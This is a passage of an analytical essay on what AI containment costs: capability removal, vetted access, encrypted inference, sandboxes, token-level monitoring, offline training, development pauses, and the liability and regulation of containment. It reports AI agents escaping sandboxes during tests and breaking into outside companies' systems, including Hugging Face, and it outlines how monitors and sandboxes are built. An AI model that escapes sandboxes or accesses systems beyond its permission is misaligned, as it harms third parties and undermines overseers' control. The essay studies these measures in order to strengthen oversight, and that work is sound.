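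Roland and colleagues compared five of these combinations with five models trained on filtered data. The modular model performed about the same as the filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it lost, for a fifth of the training cost. This held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. They caution that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps substantially with a useful one. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

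Both methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the router to send hazardous material there, and then deleted the new experts. A light round of RMU targeted the hazardous knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model. On Qwen3.5, the hazardous biology score was 80.8% with the extra experts and 32.4% without them. It rose only to 42.8% after the ordinary further training that undid RMU. The score on another model, Intern-S2, rose more, from 29.6% to 55.0%.

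Scores fell most in subjects close to the one removed. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, but they accounted for 57–75% of the drop in the overall score. That implies a fall of roughly 20 points or more in those subjects, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points in the others. Such a loss would be noticeable to a hospital but probably not to a law firm. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4 also unexpectedly lowered its score on school mathematics from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later training reversed most of the drop.

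The cybersecurity results call for particular caution because these experiments tested the models' knowledge and text prediction, not whether a model could still find a flaw in a program. That skill may come largely from understanding ordinary code, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model's ability to program.

### Keeping the ability and limiting who may use it

A developer can also leave a dangerous ability in the model and offer it only to people it trusts. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much damage to be released generally. Сизов reports that the company instead gave a limited number of organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for protecting critical software and infrastructure. In early June it extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, and about a week later it released Fable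 5, a restricted public version of Mythos.

Withholding the model let the chosen defenders use its security skills but delayed most customers' access to its other abilities. Removing the security skills would have avoided that delay, but the defenders would have had to work without them. Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders secure critical systems and safeguards improve, so part of the loss from withholding the model should be temporary.

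Anthropic has since made vetting a regular service. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* explains that anyone may use its generally available models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own programs. Classifiers may interrupt other security work, such as analysing malicious software or confirming that a flaw can be exploited, but security professionals who need to do this work can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* (2026) reports that the programme expanded from one access level to three in October and now includes Mythos 5.1. The programme is not available to free-plan users. OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

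Vetting preserves most of an ability's value when a few customers account for most of its legitimate use. In an invented example, a model's advanced security skills are worth $10 million a year, of which $8 million comes from 200 specialist firms. Removing the skills loses $10 million. Restricting them to those firms loses $2 million, and vetting the firms at $5,000 each costs another $1 million, for a total of $3 million. Removal would have to prevent over $7 million more harm than vetting to be the better choice. The difference would be small for an ability with very few legitimate users.

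Researchers are also working on ways to enforce such distinctions inside the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a model learns to refuse hazardous requests unless the provider's software inserts a special marker. *No More, No Less* (2026) proposes "least-privilege language models", in which the provider sets how much of the model's internal ability each user can draw on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a provider trains a model without the dangerous information and gives trusted users a database that contains it. Their filtered models could still use such information when somebody supplied it.

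Vetting customers does not work for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls who runs them. Removing dangerous capabilities before release is the main option for these models. Vetting also addresses only misuse by customers. If an intruder hijacks a vetted customer's agent, or the model itself misbehaves, the model still has the dangerous capability, and the damage depends on what the agent can access.

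## What the containment itself costs developers

A restriction can be too expensive to build or run even if it leaves the system just as useful. This is the third premise of the "safe but useless" argument, and corresponds to the running cost *k* in the inequality. Containment takes extra computing, equipment and engineers' time, and causes delay. The heaviest methods require far more than the ones in commercial use.

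### Running a model on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is a way of calculating with data without decrypting it. For a toy version, take 7 as the secret key and encrypt each number by multiplying it by 7, so that 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. A stranger who adds 21 and 35 gets 56. The owner of the key divides by 7 and gets 8, the sum of two numbers that the stranger never saw. Anybody could break this code, but real schemes also let a stranger calculate on scrambled numbers. *Fully* homomorphic encryption allows any number of additions and multiplications, which is enough to run a language model approximately:

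1. The user encrypts a prompt with a key that never leaves the user's computer.
2. The server runs the model's calculations on the encrypted prompt.
3. The server returns an encrypted answer, which only the user can decrypt.

The company running the model cannot read the prompt or the answer. The model's intermediate results are also always encrypted, so no software on the server ever has the plain text.

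Researchers developed these systems to protect customers' privacy. If one were used to contain an AI, the people guarding the AI would keep the key. Everything the AI produced would be scrambled until they decrypted it, so it could not send a usable message to anyone else. Splitting the key among several organisations would stop any one of them from controlling the AI alone, but would take even more computing.

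The encryption would not protect the guards from being persuaded by what they read, and it doesn't guarantee an honest answer. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) makes the standard assumption that the server performs the agreed calculation correctly and would at most try to learn more than it should. A hostile AI in control of the server might not perform that calculation.

The method is slow partly because encrypted data takes up so much space. *Rosemary* (2026) reports that encryption increases memory use by 1,000 to 100,000 times, and that Llama 3 8B, a small language model whose 8 billion parameters normally fit in about 16 gigabytes, can need about 112 terabytes. Moving the data can take longer than calculating with it. In a simulation of specialised hardware running an image classifier, reading from storage took about 70% of the time.

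Real schemes also hide each number behind a little random noise, which builds up during the calculation. Yu and colleagues explain that freshly encrypted data has a fixed number of levels and each multiplication uses one up. When none are left, the server has to refresh the data, a step called bootstrapping. In *TurboFHE* (2026), You, Yang and colleagues measured one refresh at 31.8 milliseconds on an A100, a graphics processor common in data centres. According to *EncFormer* (2026), an A100 can run the whole of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, in about 4.5 milliseconds without encryption. One refresh therefore takes about seven times as long as running the whole unencrypted model, and an encrypted model needs many refreshes.

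By one forum estimate, an encrypted AI needs 100 to 1,000,000 times the normal computation. Its author claims no expertise in cryptography, and the range is too wide for budgeting. Measurements of language models narrow it somewhat. The first row of the table is for THOR, a system from 2025.

| Source of the figure | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, as cited by You and colleagues | Run BERT-Base once | One A100 | 602 seconds |
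| You and colleagues | Run BERT-Base once | One A100 | 24.6 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Read a 128-token prompt with Llama 3 8B | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Yu and colleagues | Write one token with Llama 3 8B | Graphics processor | Just under 100 seconds |

The unencrypted model took 4.5 milliseconds. THOR was about 130,000 times slower, and the system built by You and colleagues was about 5,500 times slower. These ratios are rough because different teams measured the encrypted and unencrypted versions. *EncFormer* reports a slowdown of about 30,000 times for a design that combines homomorphic encryption with another cryptographic method. All three figures are within the forum range and well above its lower end.

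Progress has been fast. You et al. cut THOR's time by a factor of 24, and another improvement of that size would reduce the overhead to a factor of about 220. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reduced the time for one run of Llama 3 8B from 1,651.9 seconds with THOR's method to 366.4 seconds on the same hardware. Adding hardware helps less, since eight H100s were only 3.7 times as fast as one.

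At just under 100 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes nearly 14 hours. A 5,500-fold overhead would raise the computing cost of a one-cent answer to $55. It would stretch a 44-minute task, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, to about five and a half months. An encrypted agent would also have to wait for its guards to decrypt each web search before anyone could run it. The third premise is therefore true of homomorphic encryption for chatbots and agents. The method might still suit a few extremely valuable questions of the kind Turchin wants to ration, if the people asking them can wait.

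### Containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes that AI companies use work on unencrypted data and need far less computing. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes OpenAI's design as a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. The container limits which files and processes a program can reach. The virtual machine has its own operating system, so a program that gets out of the container still doesn't control the physical server.

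In both kinds of sandbox, most of a program's instructions run directly on the processor. The sandbox adds work mainly at start-up and when the program opens a file or uses the network, because it has to check those requests or pass them on. Programs that mostly calculate typically slow down by a few per cent.

Sandboxing slows only part of an AI system. A language model usually runs on separate hardware and sends the sandbox only the commands and code to be run. If those take up 10% of an agent's time and the sandbox makes them take 20% longer, the whole job takes 2% longer. Homomorphic encryption, by contrast, slows every step of the model's own calculation.

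Sandboxes cost more to maintain than to run, because a capable model may find previously unknown flaws in them. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI told its most powerful models to try to break through its internal barriers, and that they used hundreds of billions of tokens doing so. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) roughly estimates the cost of these tests at tens of millions of yuan, or about $1.4 million to $13 million at seven yuan to the dollar.

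The estimate covers the tokens, but people did much of the remaining work. In another Chinese-language report, *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, 林 (2026) says OpenAI ran the tests in an isolated copy of its research infrastructure. Its security and infrastructure staff then reproduced each problem and confirmed the fix.

Some models escaped their sandboxes during the tests. According to Kitson, OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel and to the open-source sandboxing projects Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers. Other developers use the same software, so they benefit from fixes they did not pay for.

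### Monitoring every token

Monitoring, which OpenAI combines with the ability to stop a job, has the largest computing overhead that the company has published. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than updating it. A job that needs 1,000 hours of inference on a given set of processors would need about 200 more for the monitors, though the share varies substantially from job to job.

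Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. Such an investigation takes more computing than checking a chat for forbidden subjects. Anthropic's newest classifiers do that simpler check and add less than 1% to the cost of running a model.

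Monitoring also takes up staff time. When a likely violation of an important security boundary is detected, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams are alerted. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved alarm can therefore delay research as well as interrupt these teams.

### Training on a copy of the web

A model that will search the web for customers has to practise searching. OpenAI used to let models in training reach the live internet, but in October 2026 it announced that all reinforcement learning for its frontier models is now offline. Its engineers store and index many real web pages in advance, and the model searches and browses that collection. The model can also run code and operate a computer, within limits that depend on the task.

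OpenAI could have avoided this work by removing web tasks from training, but 程 points out that the training would then no longer resemble the model's later job. Stored pages keep most of the resemblance, but they go out of date and are a poorer substitute for interactive websites. Artificial websites for testing agents, such as the benchmark WebArena, already existed, so OpenAI did not have to invent the method.

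Moving frontier training offline seems to have been easier than people in the industry expected. *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), a Czech report, cites TechCrunch as saying that people at AI laboratories had recently called offline development almost unfeasible. Yet OpenAI was doing its frontier training offline within about three months of the July incident at Hugging Face. This is a reason for caution when developers say a restriction would be impossibly expensive, although few of them have OpenAI's resources.

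The isolation is also incomplete, because OpenAI still needs outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, and its engineers have to keep guarding them. OpenAI notes that its research environments differ from its customers' environments because models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. A customer's agent may not need such strict containment. Other laboratories are also increasing isolation, and Kitson reports that Anthropic recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

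### Pauses and delays

Developers have been most open about how containment delays their work. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

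In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold for longer, while smaller experiments continued. A second pause, after another incident, lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The two pauses totaled 25 days, or about 7% of the year. This figure overstates the lost research because OpenAI continued other work, but it also excludes the extra time the largest run was on hold.

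OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is modeled on the safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Writing and reviewing one takes up the time of people who understand the system well and who would often otherwise be improving it.

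Days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary as long as they kept working, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 2 September, Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training as well, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. A developer that pauses loses less ground to its rivals if they pause too.

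On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, much as it had withheld Mythos Preview in April.

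In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay's length. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay, so it can presumably make up much of the lost time.

For the third premise, this estimate suggests that a six-week delay sets back a developer's technical progress very little. It also means that the delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time, so its benefit depends almost entirely on what Anthropic's engineers do with the six weeks. The commercial cost could be larger than the technical setback. If the next model would have earned $100 million a week more than the current one, and the delay pushes its release back by the full six weeks, Anthropic loses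 or postpones $600 million in sales.

### What weak containment costs

Some of these expenses should be counted among the losses that containment prevents, rather than as costs of containment. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. OpenAI's August pause and much of its rebuilding followed directly from one of these incidents. If OpenAI had trained its models offline from the start, it would still have paid for the stored web pages and the stronger sandboxes, but it could have introduced them on a schedule and might not have had to stop work.

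OpenAI has not said how much its response cost, only that meeting the new standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The July incident also had costs for outsiders, which a developer counting only its own losses would leave out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the incident affected four services besides Hugging Face.

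Developers may also have underestimated how likely such incidents were. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says his research group published a paper in 2025 on software and hardware to make sandbox escapes harder. Even then, some people told security researchers they were guarding against a "sci-fi eventuality". Someone who believed that would have set *p*, the chance of a serious accident without containment, close to zero and concluded that even cheap containment was a waste of money.

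The companies kept developing frontier AI despite the incidents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping. If containment had made their business unprofitable, they would have had to abandon either the containment or the models. Instead, they chose to pay for more containment and continue their work.

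### Containment as a share of the budget

Published figures cover only part of the cost of containment, so comparing it with a developer's budget requires assumptions. A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, including $2 billion on frontier training and testing subject to the strictest rules. It employs 200 people on containment at $1 million each. The 20% for monitoring and the 25 days of pauses are OpenAI's figures, and the $10 million for attack tests is within the range that 程 suggests. The other amounts are invented.

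| Cost | How it is calculated | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 20% of $2 billion | $400 million |
| Pauses | 25 days of idle computers, out of 365 | $137 million |
| Staff | 200 people at $1 million | $200 million |
| Attack tests | Tokens only | $10 million |
| **Total** | | **$747 million** |

The total is about 7.5% of the developer's computing budget. If the developer's revenue were $20 billion, containment would cost less than 4% of that. The table probably overstates the costs in the first two rows, since not all the covered computing is inference and paused computers can often do other work. It also leaves out sales lost to delay, which could easily exceed the total in a year when a major release is late.

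Monitoring is the largest cost, and its estimate depends most on the assumptions. If the developer monitored all $10 billion of its computing at the same rate, monitoring alone would cost $2 billion. That would be substantial, but still tiny compared with an overhead of several thousand times.

The cost of monitoring grows with the amount of computing, but finding flaws in a sandbox costs about the same for any developer, so it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Spending $10 million on it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and 10% at one that brings in $100 million. A small company that builds agents on someone else's model can avoid much of this expense by renting sandboxes or using open-source ones that larger companies have already tested. A small company that trains frontier models would have to pay for more of the work itself.

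## How much restriction would cost the economy, and who would pay

The fourth premise of the "safe but useless" argument is that a developer can afford containment and still lose its customers to a rival that does without it. A government could protect careful developers by restricting their rivals too, but the whole economy might then grow more slowly. An economy's loss from restricting all AI differs in size from a company's loss from restricting only its own, and it falls on different people.

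### Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2025), compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI agents work at least as well as people and can copy themselves.

Both economies produce their output (*Y*) from capital (*K*), technology (*A*) and labour (*L*), according to a standard formula:

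*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

*L* includes only people in Tool World, but in Agent World it also includes AI agents, each of which does the work of one to ten people. Companies in Agent World can add workers by buying computers, so growth no longer depends on a human population that increases by only 0.5–0.7% a year.

AI also affects how fast technology improves. Researchers in both economies look for new ideas, and each idea is harder to find than the one before. Tools make a human researcher 10–90% more productive. Agents do research by themselves, and each does the work of between one and 20 human researchers. Their number depends on how much the economy spends on computing and how many agents a given amount of computing can run. Nobody knows how many that will be, so Sytsma varied it by a factor of a thousand. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents starts to grow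 faster than the hardware as computing gets cheaper.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 its output is on average 3.55 times that of Tool World. Sytsma rounds this figure to three, 3.6 and nearly four in different places. A few runs with explosive growth pull the average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output in 2045 would be about 1.65 times Tool World's (1.046^20 divided by 1.02^20), which is still a large difference but less than half the average ratio.

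Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. Agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power. The formula for research in Agent World also leaves out the help that tools give to human researchers, which probably explains how Agent World could grow more slowly despite having more options.

The number of agents that a unit of computing can run affected the growth gap more than anything else in the model. Spending on computing and the agents' skill at research also had large effects. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but the gap exceeded 30 percentage points a year by 2045 when they made up 90% or more. The fastest growth therefore comes from automating research almost completely, and an economy could forgo that level of automation and still use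 agents for office work.

### Why the gap overstates the cost of containment

Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits of agents. In Agent World, every agent is safe and does what people want, displaced workers find other productive things to do, and there is enough electricity. Agents can also replace people in any job. If they needed human colleagues, the size of the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too.

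The model also understates the benefit of tools, because in it they raise output only by helping researchers. Software that let every accountant do twice as much work would add nothing to output. Yet Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14–60% in a range of occupations. If tools made every worker just 14% more productive, the formula implies that output would rise by about 9%, three times the total benefit of tools in the model by 2045.

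The two worlds are extremes. A coding agent in a sandbox belongs in neither, since it works by itself but cannot reach everything. The growth gap measures the cost of having no agents at all. A country that allowed agents but required companies to contain them would lose less, though Sytsma did not model how much less. The gap is not a certain upper limit on the cost of containment, because it could widen after 2045 and agents might make research easier in ways the model does not allow for.

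He also calculated how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to make up for its slower growth. A government with little aversion to risk would need it to be worth 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, while a very cautious one would need 1.2 times, or about $32 trillion for the United States. Cautious governments need less because they give little weight to the few runs in which agents make everyone extremely rich. These sums are large, but a 10% chance of a disaster that destroyed 12 years' output would be an expected loss about equal to the lower one.

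### Weighing growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% as an illustration.

People should keep using this AI until a year of life is worth 10 times what they consume in a year. That threshold is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about 6 times annual consumption (about $250,000 compared with $40,000). The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

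How fast the ratio rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. On a logarithmic scale of well-being, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55. This takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start in either case.

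Jones also considered a risk that people run only once. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and only 7.1% to get infinite consumption immediately. But if the faster-growing economy also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because longer lives make up for a risk of death much better than money does.

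The harm from restricting AI therefore depends on which benefits people lose. A restricted AI that still helped cure diseases would keep much of the benefit that justifies the risk in Jones's model, even if it added little to consumption.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models AI adoption as a choice made industry by industry, rather than a single decision to use AI or stop. In the model, AI increases growth but may turn out to be very harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years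 without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

The best plan is to adopt AI first in the industries where it could do the least damage, then speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because it can do more damage, and because a delay matters less when the eventual gains are large.

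These periods depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn more if the technology is used early. For example, OpenAI learned about weaknesses in its sandboxes from the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

Containment could also make it worthwhile to adopt AI sooner. In the example, industries have a 50% chance of being stuck with AI after a disaster. That chance would be lower for a company that keeps its agents separate from its essential systems, because it could remove the agents more easily.

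### What tools could deliver

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, argue that people can have most of the benefits of AI without its most dangerous forms. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent anyone from building an AI system that matches or exceeds the best people in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. He calls a system a tool if it lacks at least one of these properties or if people can reliably control it. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions may be general and intelligent but is not autonomous.

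Aguirre thinks such tools can give people "(almost) everything humanity wants", including better medicine, faster science and better education. Sytsma reports that Tegmark expects controllable tools to bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development.

Sytsma and Aguirre define tools differently, so Tool World's gain of 3% in 20 years doesn't necessarily refute Aguirre's argument. Sytsma's tools never replace a worker, whereas Aguirre's could replace every taxi driver. Aguirre would also allow some autonomy within guaranteed limits, so some of what he calls tools are contained agents.

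The AI-written proofs of 2026 partly support Aguirre's argument, although having to consult a person at every step would have slowed Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Aguirre does not estimate how much output an economy would lose by relying on tools. He also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

### When rivals do not restrain themselves

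Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, expected owners to free restricted AI systems. A free AI can serve its owner better than a confined one, so it is unlikely that every owner will accept confinement. They gave military examples as well as commercial ones. Armed forces were moving from weapons that needed a person's approval for each attack to weapons that a person only supervised, and operators of some missile defences had just seconds to override the computer. A country losing a war might release even a dangerous AI if it saw no other hope.

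If a single uncontained superintelligence could cause a global catastrophe, confinement protects the world only if everyone adopts it. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore thought that regulation had to be global. But containment can protect against ordinary accidents without universal adoption. A bank that contains its own agent protects its customers' accounts from that agent, whatever other banks do.

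The bank may still choose not to contain its agent if other people would bear most of the loss. Let *s* be the share of the loss that a company bears itself. The inequality for when containment pays the company then becomes:

*s*(*p* − *q*)*L* > (1 − *u*)*V* + *k*

For society as a whole *s* is 1, because every part of the loss falls on somebody, but for a company it is usually lower. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt a risky technology too early. They may also adopt it in the wrong places first. Disinformation, for example, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

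Competition makes this worse. For the imaginary company whose agent handled customer accounts, limiting the agent's access cost $1.5 million a year and prevented $4 million in expected losses. Suppose the company bears half of any loss and has an identical rival. If only one of them limits its agent, $1 million of business a year moves to its rival. For simplicity, the size of a possible accident stays the same. The table shows the company's expected yearly earnings after its share of the losses.

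| | Rival limits its agent | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company limits its agent | $8.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Company does not | $8.5 million | $7.5 million |

The company earns $0.5 million more by leaving its agent unrestricted, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both leave their agents unrestricted and earn $7.5 million each, although they would earn $8 million each if both limited them. Leaving both agents unrestricted also raises other people's expected losses from $1 million to $5 million a year.

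What the companies do depends on *s*:

- **Above 62.5%**, each company limits its agent without being told to, because its share of the $4 million is more than the $2.5 million it would lose in costs and customers.
- **Between 37.5% and 62.5%**, neither acts alone, but both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. The rule would stop customers from moving, and each company's cost would fall to $1.5 million.
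- **Below 37.5%**, both would oppose the rule, even though it would benefit society.

The fourth premise is therefore true of some markets, but it depends on buyers wanting less contained systems. Buyers who would suffer from an accident have a reason to want more containment. If the other half of the loss falls on the company's customers, limited access saves them $2 million a year, and they should be willing to pay extra for it. But they first need to know about the risk and be able to tell which agents are well contained. Strangers have no such influence because they aren't choosing a supplier. Hugging Face was in this position when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

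Cheaper containment would also help. If limiting access cost the company only $0.5 million a year, the company would limit it even with a careless rival, as long as it bore more than 37.5% of the loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended developing ready-made confinement software to make containment cheaper, but warned that it could make researchers overconfident.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law raises *s* by making companies pay for harm to others. Under ordinary fault-based liability, a victim has to show that somebody was negligent. Aguirre argues that negligence is too hard to prove with AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and many companies may have helped to build one. Lawsuits also take years. He proposes strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, which means a developer would pay for the harm even if it was careful.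 Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves.

Developers could escape strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, which would directly reward containment. In the example, containing the agent would save a company $4.5 million a year if it expected to bear all the losses from an uncontained agent but only half the losses from a contained one. The saving would be $2 million a year if it expected to bear half the losses in both cases.

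The European Union has moved partway towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay when defects cause injuries or damage private property or data, even if they were not negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it raises *s* much more for the maker of a household robot than for the maker of an agent that sends a customer's money to the wrong account.

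Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company with $40 million cannot pay $100 million in damages, so its share of that loss, *s*, cannot exceed 40%. In the example, a 40% share is enough to make the company welcome a common rule but not to make it act alone. For a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars, *s* would be close to zero for any developer. Aguirre proposes holding executives personally responsible in some cases, but he accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters and that preventing them will require regulation.

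Compulsory insurance can help with losses that are too big for a company to pay but not too big for an insurer. If the company had to insure against the full $100 million, a fair premium would be $5 million a year for the uncontained agent and $1 million for the contained one. Containing the agent would save the company $4 million a year, the same as if it bore the whole loss itself. But this works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart. If it charged every company $3 million, containment would save nothing on premiums. Insurers normally set premiums from records of past accidents, and for AI agents those records are short and quickly go out of date.

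Making companies pay more can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Patents are a rough measure of lost useful products, since the fall may include implants that would have hurt people. Still, companies may respond to a higher *s* by leaving the market instead of making their products safer. Aguirre hopes developers of full AGI will respond this way, but the same response from developers of ordinary agents would be a drawback of the policy.

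### Taxes, licences and common rules

A tax can make up the difference between a company's losses and society's. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate that the right tax on using a risky technology equals the expected damage that the company does not bear. In the example, this would be $2.5 million a year for an uncontained agent and $0.5 million for a contained one. By containing its agent, the company would save $2 million in tax and $2 million in its own expected losses, so it would contain the agent even if its rival were careless.

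To set this tax, a government has to know how much damage AI could do in each industry. If it doesn't, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" (unrelated to the sandboxes that run untrusted code), which keeps AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They prove that in their model some such policy is always better than no regulation, as long as every company bears less than the full damage. The proof doesn't show which industries to choose.

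A licence that requires containment works even if *s* is zero, because an uncontained product cannot legally earn anything. Aguirre proposes tiered licences, under which developers of modest systems would only have to notify a regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would have to provide numerical guarantees of safety and controllability before they started building. Rules that apply to all developers leave *s* unchanged but raise *u*, because customers can no longer move to an unlicensed rival.

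The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the nearest existing example in Aguirre's account. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk ones, and it applies to any company that provides AI in the EU. Aguirre objects that enforcement against American companies is weak, that military AI is exempt and that the Act does not prevent the development of superintelligence. An amendment has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, a company that contains a high-risk system early may still have to compete with companies that wait to contain theirs.

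American companies have resisted such rules. Aguirre says most AI companies publicly or privately opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill he considers mild, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In the example, companies that bear little of the loss would do the same, but the AI companies may also have thought the bill was badly written.

Licensing also requires a legal definition of the systems it covers. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that attempts to draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI had failed. Aguirre would start with the amount of computing, which is easier to measure, and cap it at 10^27 operations for training. But he notes that in image recognition, the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, the cap would need frequent tightening, because after five years a developer could do with 10^27 operations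 what had once taken nearly 10^29.

National rules do not bind foreign rivals, so a country that was the only one to give up agents could fall far behind. Sytsma did not model trade or conflict between countries, but notes that different choices could greatly shift global power. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that AI is easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons.

Aguirre replies that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. One firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Governments that agreed on a limit could have it built into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. This would depend on the United States and China both wanting the limit, and would become less effective as ordinary chips improved.

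### Who controls a contained system

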